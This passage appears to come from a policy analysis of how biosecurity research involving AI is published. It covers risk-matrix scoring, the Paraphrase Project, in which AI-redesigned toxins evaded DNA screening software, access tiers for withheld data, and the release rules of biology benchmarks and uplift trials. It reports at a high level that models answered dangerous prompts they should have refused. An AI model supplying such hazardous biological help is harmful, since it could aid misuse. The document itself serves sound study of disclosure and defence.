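### Rare disasters all score 1

The lowest likelihood score covers every chance up to 20%. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that this gives 0.01% and 1% the same score, although the second is a hundred times greater. In biosecurity, most estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are fall within this score.

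For example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median answer of 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. People at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 200, but both would enter a 1 on RAND's form.

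The scale also can't register large changes in risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several dangerous capabilities, and fell to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen orders. All three estimates get a likelihood score of 1. They are also estimates of total risk, and a single report would add much less. If reviewers score the chance of a catastrophe, the likelihood score will almost always be 1, and the consequence score alone will determine the risk group.

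Some of these faults are common to risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which RAND cites, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe hazards are also less likely, as they usually are in biosecurity, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Krisper compares two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. On a US military risk matrix, the weekly leak gets the higher rating, although the smaller, more frequent leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper also notes that people avoid the ends of a scale. If a cautious reviewer rates a 0.3% risk as 2 instead of 1 on RAND's scale, the rating implies a risk of at least 20%, more than sixty times the actual figure.

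A scale with narrower likelihood ranges at the low end would help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register as an example of the same kind of scoring, in which numbers stand for broad categories, but the register's low-end ranges are much narrower than those on RAND's form.

| Score | RAND's form | UK National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|
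| 1 | Up to 20% | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 20–45% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 45–55% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 55–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 25% |

On the UK scale, the experts' baseline of 0.3% scores 2 and their estimate of 1.5% scores 3. The ranges come from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which tested different matrix designs on 2,699 people. Readers understood an uneven scale better when its labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. A matrix was not always clearer than a paragraph of text.

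Nearly any single report would score a 1 even on the UK scale, so a reviewer sometimes has to estimate the numbers directly. Atanda and colleagues advise reviewers to treat the matrix as only one view of the risk, take special care with unlikely but severe outcomes, and consider calculating the expected harm or comparing the case with other rare disasters.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes this kind of calculation for AI models rather than documents. It estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make and use a pathogen, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

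The same death toll can be used for the hypothetical report. If publishing the worked solutions raised the annual chance of such an epidemic by one in 100,000, the expected toll would be 14 deaths a year until the information came out anyway. At one in ten million, it would be 0.14. Most people would withhold the solutions in the first case, and many would publish them in the second if doing so helped other researchers. Neither probability is easy to defend, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Reviewers who gave these two probabilities would know that they disagreed by a factor of 100, whereas on RAND's form both would have written 1.

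### Publishing without the methodology

If the centre removed the whole methodology from the hypothetical report, it would publish little more than six success rates. Readers couldn't tell whether a low rate reflected a weak model or a weak test, and outsiders would lack the details needed to find mistakes, as they did at first with botulinum toxin H.

Atanda and colleagues partly answer this by calling their list of actions a starting guide and letting managers choose others. The list also gives methodology as an example of hazardous information, which suggests that harmless parts of a method could stay. On that reading, the centre could publish the task descriptions, scoring rules and model versions, and remove only the worked solutions and perhaps the most effective prompts. But the paper's example removes the methodology without qualification, and a busy manager might do the same. It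 would be better to remove specific passages and record a reason for each.

The scores also leave out the benefits of publishing. Two reports with the same scores get the same recommended action, even if one would be far more useful to defenders. Managers are supposed to weigh the benefits that the researcher describes in Part I, so how much those benefits affect the decision depends on how closely managers consider that description.

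The recommended action for the high-risk group is to share the full version privately, which would let some outsiders check the work. However, one member of RAND's expert panel warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even when only people who need it are supposed to see it. The editor of *Nature* had similar doubts about sharing the bird flu papers.

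### A decision made inside the organisation

RAND's managers make the final decision, working with the lead researcher. If a hazard seems new, severe or hard to judge, they can convene a Biosecurity Review Board of staff and outside experts. The board can recommend full publication, publication with cuts, restricted sharing or stopping the work, but "all decisions remain internal to the Center".

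The RAND paper acknowledges that self-regulation can fall short. It recommends that organisations appoint an official or committee to check that researchers complete the forms. It also suggests logging decisions and the reasons for them, and publishing anonymised case summaries or overall statistics. Statistics could usefully show that a centre removes the methodology from most of its reports, but they wouldn't help an outsider judge whether a particular cut was justified.

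This matters more if an AI company adopts the form, because RAND doesn't sell the models it tests. A company that wanted to hide a weak test could enter scores of 3 and 2, remove the methodology and truthfully say that it had followed a published biosecurity procedure. The outside members of the company's review board could read the full report and say publicly whether they agreed with the scores and the cuts, which would provide the kind of independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues propose.

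## The Paraphrase Project and its publication in Science

RAND's form can include an instruction for managers to share a report only with people who need it, but somebody still has to hold the report and decide who those people are. When the NSABB wanted to restrict the bird flu papers, nobody was ready to do that job. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper whose authors had recruited and funded a nonprofit to do it.

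Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers and use it to produce proteins. Many suppliers check who the customer is and run each order through software that looks for genes from toxins and dangerous microbes. The paper describes how Microsoft and its partners tested whether this software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because the AI tools changed a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, much as a paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps the meaning.

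### 72 proteins and four screening tools

The project began when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used open-source design tools to generate thousands of versions of the poison ricin. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz said that the versions went undetected at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives the miss rate in its title. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that he tried 10,000 versions of a toxin and almost none were caught (*Preventing the next bioweapon*).

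The team expanded the test to 72 proteins of concern because a fix that worked on ricin might not have worked on other proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, mostly ones that governments already control, and ten came from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 variants. The team ran them through four screening tools, then again after the tools' developers had written patches.

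Many of the variants would probably not have worked as proteins, and missing a harmless one doesn't matter much. The researchers therefore used computer predictions to estimate how realistic each variant was and how closely its shape matched the original, and concentrated on those that scored well on both. Before the patches, results for this group varied a lot between tools, and in some cases a tool flagged hardly any. After the patches, the tools caught 97% on average, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in their December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

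The remaining 3% is a share of the variants most likely to work, not of all 76,000. It is also an average across four tools, so it can hide a weak one. If, say, the tools had caught 100%, 100%, 99% and 89%, the average would be 97%, but a supplier using the last one would miss about one variant in nine.

Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that laboratory work would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Some of the team later contributed to *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, which used harmless proteins instead. Its results are reassuring, within the limits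 of a test on substitutes, because they suggest that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the patched software.

### From a private warning to a public paper

Horvitz brought a printed copy of the ricin study to the workshop. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann followed the advice. They told a few trusted contacts, including some in government, and worked with the suppliers and the makers of the screening software. They borrowed this procedure from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately and publish after a fix.

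Wittmann said the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. Checking that the patches worked on other proteins and improving them took much longer, and the partners kept the work confidential for about ten months. Around July 2024 they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The public learned of the flaw in December 2024.

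| Date | Who was told | What the team kept back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Trusted contacts, officials and some suppliers | The whole study, from everyone else |
| About July 2024 | Members of the industry consortium | Everything, from the public |
| December 2024 | The public, in a preprint | Many details that the *Science* paper later restored |
| October 2025 | The public, in *Science* | The variant sequences, the record of which ones the tools flagged, and the code |

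According to Horvitz, the ricin study that McKelvey wanted kept confidential is now part of the appendix to the *Science* paper. It made sense to withhold the study in 2023, when suppliers had not yet fixed the vulnerability it described, and to publish it in 2025, by which time most of them had a patch.

The order of disclosure also avoided the problem that arose with botulinum toxin H, because the people who could write the fix, several of whom became co-authors, had the variants almost from the start.

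Publishing the study was harder than making the repair. The authors sent *Science* a manuscript that left out sensitive details and explained why. The Tech reports that the journal rejected this first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the study from. The rejection did not surprise Horvitz, because the authors had kept the description vague to stop the wrong people from reproducing the work. According to Horvitz, the peer reviewers asked for some of the missing details.

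Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish and how. The ten months of secrecy are easy to justify because suppliers were still improving their defences. Much of the rest of the delay happened because the team had no procedure to follow. The preprint limited the damage by giving outsiders the main finding ten months before the journal did.

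### How IBBIS controls the files

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a nonprofit in Geneva. It grew out of a 2020 call by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a common way to screen DNA orders, and started work in 2024, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts. It offers its own free screening software. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, co-wrote the *Science* paper.

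She and her co-authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers by how much easier each would make a misuser's work:

1. The sequences of the redesigned proteins.
2. The same sequences, with a record of whether the screening tools flagged them.
3. The code that produced them, ready to run.

A researcher who wants any of this material must give IBBIS a name, an affiliation and a purpose. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Alexanian said the checks were modelled on those DNA suppliers already make on their customers, and that most people with a recognisable employer and a sensible reason should pass. Applicants with no affiliation can explain why. If IBBIS turns an applicant down, it lists its reasons and invites a reply.

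The scheme also has to last, because the files could stay sensitive for longer than a grant or a job lasts. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea from a Stanford study of AI that has funding for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The scheme also provides for releasing the files once the risk has fallen.

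*Science* accepted this arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard. An earlier team, which used AI to generate 40,000 candidate molecules with the properties of nerve agents, had published its warning without openly releasing the structures. The California researchers had also published without openly releasing their toxin's genetic sequence. The journals in both cases accepted the omission, but *Science* also accepted a procedure for obtaining the withheld material.

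The procedure addresses most of the practical complaints that Philip Campbell of *Nature* made about the bird flu papers. Somebody holds the data, somebody decides who may see it, and both tasks are funded. It does not resolve his doubt that anything sent to a university could stay confidential, because a non-disclosure agreement gives people a reason to be careful but can't retrieve a leaked file.

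IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the study. Its technical lead helped write the paper, and Microsoft pays for the programme. A scientist who suspects that the 97% figure is wrong must therefore request the data from an organisation with a stake in the result. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would refuse such a request for a bad reason, but letting scientists appeal a refusal to someone outside the project would be an easy safeguard.

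The provision for later release is the vaguest part. Microsoft says the files can be declassified "when risks subside", but gives no date or test for deciding when they have. The embargo on botulinum toxin H at least named a condition, although the embargo turned out to rest on a mistake. The endowment means IBBIS never has to ask whether the restrictions are still worth paying for, so a fixed review every year or two would be sensible.

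### What would open release have added?

The design tools were already public, which is the best argument for publishing everything. A competent person could have downloaded them and generated a similar set of sequences. Alexanian said that the authors asked whether publishing each item would change the risk at all, and that this let them publish more than they otherwise would have. She thought openly releasing the sequences might make a misuser's life "a bit easier".

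Someone with only the design tools, however, would not have the record of what each screening tool flagged. If they picked one of the more promising variants at random, the average patched tool would catch it about 97 times in 100. With the record, they could choose from the roughly 3 percent it missed. This is the strongest case for withholding anything in the study, and it exists because the patch was incomplete. If the tools had caught every variant, an attacker would have learned from the record only that the attempt was hopeless.

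The authors considered the code the most sensitive item. It would have saved a misuser the nontrivial work of assembling the tools, but the parts were available to everyone, and AI models are making that sort of programming easier. The code will therefore probably lose its sensitivity sooner than its top-tier ranking suggests. It is also what an honest researcher would most want to have to repeat the study or build a better screen.

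None of the three tiers would give a misuser everything needed to make a weapon. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, said that getting from an AI-generated sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin was "far from simple" and took expertise, equipment, time and money. He added that the study had not considered whether the proteins could be made in practice, and that many might not be. The worst outcome is also less severe than in the bird flu case, since toxins aren't contagious and a single viral protein is only one part of a virus.

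People who can run a laboratory but can't set up the design software would gain most. Perhaps very few of them have bad intentions. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to cause harm "may be very close to zero". He is in a good position to know, but his figure covers only orders that aroused suspicion, so it would leave out any disguised toxin that got past the screening software before 2023.

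Some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, eWeek notes, and an attacker who bought from one of them would gain nothing from knowing what the screening software misses. This lowers the hazard that the paper added, but only because the overall protection is worse than one would assume from the 97% figure.

Hazard decay is the hardest of the four criteria to apply here, because the hazard could rise or fall over time. Every improvement in screening makes the old record of misses less useful. But the design tools are also improving, and Diggans pointed out in October 2025 that those used in the study were already two years old. He wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

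Nine months later, the team published the results of a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four patched tools performed well without further changes, and updated versions of the other two did better than before. The team concluded that the patched software works against the design tools now in wide use, but that better design tools could eventually defeat it. They expect suppliers to need a different kind of screening, but none is ready for use.

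By these criteria, the team was right to publish the finding and the existence of a fix, and to withhold the record of misses. Whether it should have withheld the sequences is less clear. Printing them might have done little harm, since anyone with the skill to use them could probably have generated their own, but few honest readers needed 76,000 sequences, and those who did could apply for access. The case for indefinite restriction is weakest for the code.

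### Pressure from both sides

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it. Others thought an engineered pandemic would be so terrible that nobody should ever share information of this kind. Alexanian also heard the argument that nobody can build defences without sharing such information.

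The second position is hard to apply to this study because it concerns pandemics, and the study mostly concerned toxins. Following it would also have prevented the researchers from telling the wider industry, since a warning to more than 40 competing companies is hard to keep secret for long. The case for full transparency is better, but its supporters would have to explain why the public needs a list of the variants that still get through screening.

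Some evidence suggests that the data mattered to readers. Alexanian said that in January 2025 she talked to scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design. They had read several papers about the biological risks of AI that contained little data, often because of worries about information hazards. They found the Paraphrase Project's preprint much more convincing, even though it contained less than the final paper. A warning that withholds all its evidence may fail to persuade the people who could act on it.

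After publication, outside scientists mostly praised how the team had handled the flaw, but raised other concerns. Casadevall asked what vulnerabilities remained undiscovered. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought that too much attention to software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programmes. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wanted protections in the design tools themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) has since proposed a way to do part of this, arguing that controlling who can use such tools makes misuse less likely and oversight easier. Controlling access would help most with future tools, since the open-source ones in the study are already in circulation.

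The access scheme does not reduce the attention hazard. A very large audience learned from news reports that AI could disguise toxins from the companies that sell DNA, and eWeek's figure of "up to 100%" described the situation before the patches. Only the delay helped, because most suppliers had fixed most of the problem by the time the headlines appeared. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire called it something "to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about".

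It is less clear how well the scheme serves the researchers it was meant for. In October 2025 Alexanian hoped that a number of people would get access, and that any who tried and failed would say why. She said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with others who had sensitive data. The supplementary data for the follow-up study of July 2026 were placed behind the same checks, so the scheme was still operating then, but that study had largely the same authors, who already had the original files. Neither that paper nor Microsoft's accounts give the number of outsiders who have applied or been approved. Those two numbers, with the reasons for any refusals, would show whether independent scientists can check the work in practice.

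## Biology benchmarks and which questions to release

Microsoft and its partners sorted their withheld files into three tiers. Benchmark makers can divide their material much more finely, because they can publish some questions and withhold others, but they have often set one rule for the whole list. WMDP published its questions after removing the most sensitive ones, SecureBio restricts access to its virology test, and BioDisclose published nearly everything except the prompts.

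### WMDP and its stand-in questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a public test because most existing ones were private and researchers working on "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) had nothing to measure their methods against. The paper counts 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, counts 1,273 biology questions.

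Li and colleagues wanted to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing it, so they wrote questions about its precursors, neighbouring topics, or components. For example, they asked about the individual parts a cyberweapon needs. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge as well.

They then filtered the questions in three stages:

1. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it at once.
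2. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged every question.
3. Outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

The second stage alone took nearly 4,000 judgements, because two experts judged each of the 1,932 biology and chemistry questions that survived. The experts were academics and technical consultants. Outside biosecurity specialists advised on which biology topics to cover, but the paper mentions no independent board that could overrule the team. It also gives no common definition of "sensitive" and no rule for settling disagreements between the two experts. Another team would therefore struggle to repeat the filtering, although anyone can inspect the questions that passed.

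The team removed 122 biology questions, about 7% of the total, and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. By that measure, the public questions are a fair substitute, and researchers lost little by not having the others.

The paper's results also support a good argument for publication that the paper doesn't make. GPT-4, which was already on sale, answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so GPT-4 probably knew the answers to about three quarters of them. Anyone who could ask a chatbot the questions could therefore already get most of the answers.

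The cautious approach may have made the test less informative. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work. They suggest this is because the benchmark was designed for unlearning research, but a rule against sensitive material would also tend to make the questions more like a quiz.

### Who can see the Virology Capabilities Test?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much closer to laboratory work. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety announced it in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, were about fixing experiments that had gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test, often drawing on problems from their own experiments, and the answers were meant to be hard to look up.

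An undated SecureBio FAQ for question contributors describes a test that matches this one, though it doesn't name it. The FAQ says the test will not be open access because AI companies might train models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and because of the "potentially sensitive nature of biological methods".

The first reason, keeping questions out of training data, is unrelated to misuse. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) gives it as the only reason for withholding the full set of VirBench, a benchmark on finding virus sequence data. A private benchmark is therefore not necessarily dangerous. If leakage were SecureBio's only worry, it could publish each question once it stopped using it. Because SecureBio gives the two reasons together, outsiders can't tell how many questions it would withhold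 for safety alone. The number may be small, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's scores on the VCT, describes the test as excluding explicitly hazardous material.

Still, the case for restricting answers is stronger for the VCT than for WMDP. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study got 43.8% of the questions right, while virologists got 22.1% in their own specialties. So for more than half of the questions, the key contained answers that the best model tested didn't give and most specialists didn't know.

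The FAQ promises the results to any organisation with a record of handling such datasets responsibly, but a critic without an institution has no obvious way to get access. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio has licensed its evaluations to several leading AI companies and has a contract with the US government. SecureBio is also due to build the VCT into the European Commission's system for assessing models.

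The licences are a little surprising, because the FAQ said that the underlying data would stay separate from AI developers. Developers may be able to run the test without reading it, but SecureBio would need to explain how. Licensing also gives SecureBio a financial reason to restrict access to the questions. There is no sign that this incentive determines its policy, but the same organisation writes the test, judges its hazard and chooses who sees it.

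### BioDisclose and its four levels

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, tested how much models disclose when asked for biomedical information they should withhold. They wrote 480 prompts based on 24 scenarios and graded each response from L0 to L3. They use the same scale to decide which responses to release.

| Level | What the response contains | Release |
|---|---|---|
| L0, refusal | No relevant technical information | Usually, after routine screening |
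| L1, conceptual | General principles, with no critical conditions or usable procedure | Usually, after routine screening |
| L2, detailed | Some relevant quantities, materials or steps, but no complete procedure | With redactions where needed |
| L3, executable | A complete procedure, with materials, ordered steps and conditions | Not openly |

If a model refuses but supplies the details anyway, the details determine the grade. Across five models, between 9.2% and 64.0% of each model's responses reached L2 or above, but fewer than 6% of any model's responses reached L3. Most of the sensitive responses are at L2, and their safety depends on how well somebody redacts them.

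The scale measures actionability well but hazard poorly. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the information was correct or would work. Their scenarios also range from pathogens to the misuse of human tissue samples, so an L3 answer about breaking a waste-disposal rule could be much less dangerous than an L2 answer about a virus. In a check against human graders, the grading software gave a lower level to about one in eleven of the responses that people had rated L2 or L3. The "routine screening" of supposedly harmless responses therefore needs to be careful enough to catch dangerous ones.

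The public release will include the list of risk areas, sanitised scenario descriptions, the grading scale, the scoring code, the overall results and prompt templates with the sensitive parts blanked out. Full prompts, operational details and the most serious responses are restricted. Applicants for the restricted material must explain their purpose, affiliation and plans for handling the data, and should agree not to pass it on. They may receive only the part they need. This resembles the IBBIS scheme for the Paraphrase Project, but the paper names no independent custodian, dedicated funding or review date.

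Blanking out the biology also leaves the wording that Zhu and colleagues used to test the safeguards, which someone could reuse with a different subject. That hazard should fade quickly as companies update their models, but updates can also make models worse at refusing dangerous requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) retested four leading models within weeks on *BioTIER*, a SecureBio benchmark of refusals. One model had improved by 28 percentage points, and two had become worse by 12 and 15 points.

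### Questions, answers and marking schemes

A question is usually less hazardous than its answer, but the difference depends on how reliably an AI model can supply the answer. Suppose someone has five questions, needs correct answers to all of them, and can only ask a model that is right 43.8% of the time. If the model's errors are independent and the person can't check the answers, the chance of getting all five right is 0.438⁵, or about 1.6%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Withholding the answers gives a lot of protection in the first case and much less in the second.

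Safeguards don't reliably stop models from answering questions they should refuse. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 prompts that models should refuse, and the most permissive model gave substantive answers to 379. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. An expert's answer key would still be valuable to a misuser because someone has checked it.

Some questions reveal more than their answers. If a question asks how to fix a fault in an approach few people have thought of, it discloses the approach, which is the idea hazard, and the answer only adds detail. A multiple-choice question also includes the correct answer, though among several wrong ones.

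The hazard of publishing a marking scheme depends on how specific it is. BioDisclose's four levels mention no pathogen or procedure, so publishing them gives almost no help to someone planning misuse. But Zhu and colleagues also listed five "critical details" for each scenario that would make a response more useful to someone trying to carry the scenario out. A list like that can be more hazardous than a full answer, because a full answer may mix the same points with unimportant ones. It would also help a novice check a model's advice, which novices generally can't do alone.

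The BioDisclose policy allows the release of "critical-detail metadata" and restricts scenario-specific operational details. On the safest reading, the public may learn whether a response contained the third detail on the list, but not what that detail was.

Readers need to know how a test is scored. Ho and Berg cite an Anthropic test whose threshold for serious concern was five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but the company had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Publishing the maximum score would not have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about such tests is justified, but doubt that information hazards explain all of it.

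### A rye loaf at three levels of detail

To illustrate how the four criteria apply to a single benchmark question, suppose the question is about bread and the harm to prevent is successfully baking a rye loaf.

At the lowest level of detail, the evaluators publish only the topic, "a fault in rye bread". At the next level, they publish the question, which asks what a baker should change when her loaf rises well but is gummy inside and she has already tried a longer bake, a hotter oven and less water. At the highest level, they add the answer and the marking scheme. The answer is that the dough is not sour enough, and more sourdough starter would help because acid slows the enzyme that breaks down starch. A response gets one mark for the acidity, one for the enzyme, and none for suggesting a longer bake.

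| Criterion | Topic only | Full question | Question, answer and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it available anyway? | Yes, everyone knows bread can go wrong | Mostly, since bakers often describe this fault | Yes, in specialist books, but a search also turns up several wrong causes |
| How actionable is it? | Not at all | Slightly, because it rules out three remedies | Very, for someone with a gummy loaf |
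| Who could use it? | Nobody | An experienced baker who can work out the rest | A home baker stuck on this fault, but not someone without an oven |
| How does the hazard age? | There is little to lose | It grows if AI models learn to answer the question | The answer stays true, but printing it adds little once a free model reliably gives it |

If bread were dangerous, the evaluators could readily publish the topic and probably the question. They would have good reason to restrict the answer and marking scheme, at least until public models could reliably diagnose the fault, and they should set a date to retest the models. Since bread is harmless, they can publish everything. The four criteria measure how much help an item adds, but the evaluators must also judge how bad the result of that help would be.

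### When harmless questions add up

Questions that reviewers judge safe individually may still be dangerous when published together. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends choosing tasks that match the steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. This makes the benchmark informative, but the full list of tasks also shows the path to anyone who wants to cause harm. Li and colleagues reduced this problem in WMDP by including no information about releasing pandemic pathogens beyond what their questions on historical attacks covered.

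Liu and colleagues omitted one task prompt from the paper, citing the risk of drawing attention to it. They defended the benchmark as a test of publicly documented abilities. This defence works well for two of the three tasks, but they report that there is no published protocol for the third, which concerns the screening of DNA orders.

Labels and results can also make an item more hazardous. Marshall and colleagues tagged each of their 542 prompts with details such as its topic, the biological agent and the skill of the person likely to ask. Sorting the prompts by those tags would give anyone a guide to what experts fear most. The data are available on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research.

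They also concealed the name of one topic in the paper, calling it CA-1. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it, and it accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. The name might be unremarkable in a list of topics, but printing it beside those figures would show readers where safeguards were missing. Withholding the name, which is two or three words long, let them publish the rest of the finding.

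Question sets can also be hazardous as training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that a narrow class of biological data should not be open by default because it could give AI models dangerous abilities. A few hundred test questions would probably teach a model little, but the material behind them might teach it more. Li and colleagues collected the papers they had used to write the WMDP biology questions, to help developers make models forget the contents. Such a collection is also a reading list chosen by experts, so it needs its own review even if every paper in it is public.

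Restricting a whole benchmark avoids these problems, but it usually withholds harmless items as well. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) published two example tasks and restricted access to the full set of 107, citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. According to Marshall and colleagues, 61 of the 107 are routine tasks drawn from the scientific literature. There may be good reasons to keep those private, such as preventing leakage, but the hazard of the other 46 does not by itself justify withholding these 61. It would be better to judge each item together with its answer, and then have someone read the whole proposed release, including the labels and results. This final reading would add little work after thousands of individual judgements.

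### Evidence of misuse

The published work on these benchmarks contains no reports of anyone using a released biology benchmark to cause harm. WMDP is the most useful case because its questions have been public since 2024. But none of this work describes a search for misuse, and someone who downloaded the questions for a bad purpose would look like any other user. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that publishing WMDP was safe. A public model could already answer most of its biology questions, which is better evidence.

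## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

A benchmark measures what a model can answer, but not whether a person could use the answers. Uplift trials test this by comparing people who have AI with people who have only ordinary resources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which some trials have not found. Two trials from February 2026 got very different results, and their teams differed in what they chose to publish.

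### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in summer 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team set a goal for each task and left participants to work out the method.

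The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

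This null result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that, by the team's calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks gave a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, at least for mid-2025 models.

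### Large gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered questions from six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

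AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's restricted benchmark, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

The two trials' results are compatible. Chan and colleagues compare them and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but still has to learn to handle cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

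### What each team published

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Published all five, as goals without instructions | Described each benchmark in a few lines and kept the private questions confidential |
| Materials | Named the cells, the harmless virus, the AI models and the websites they blocked | Named the AI models and gave the time limits and rules |
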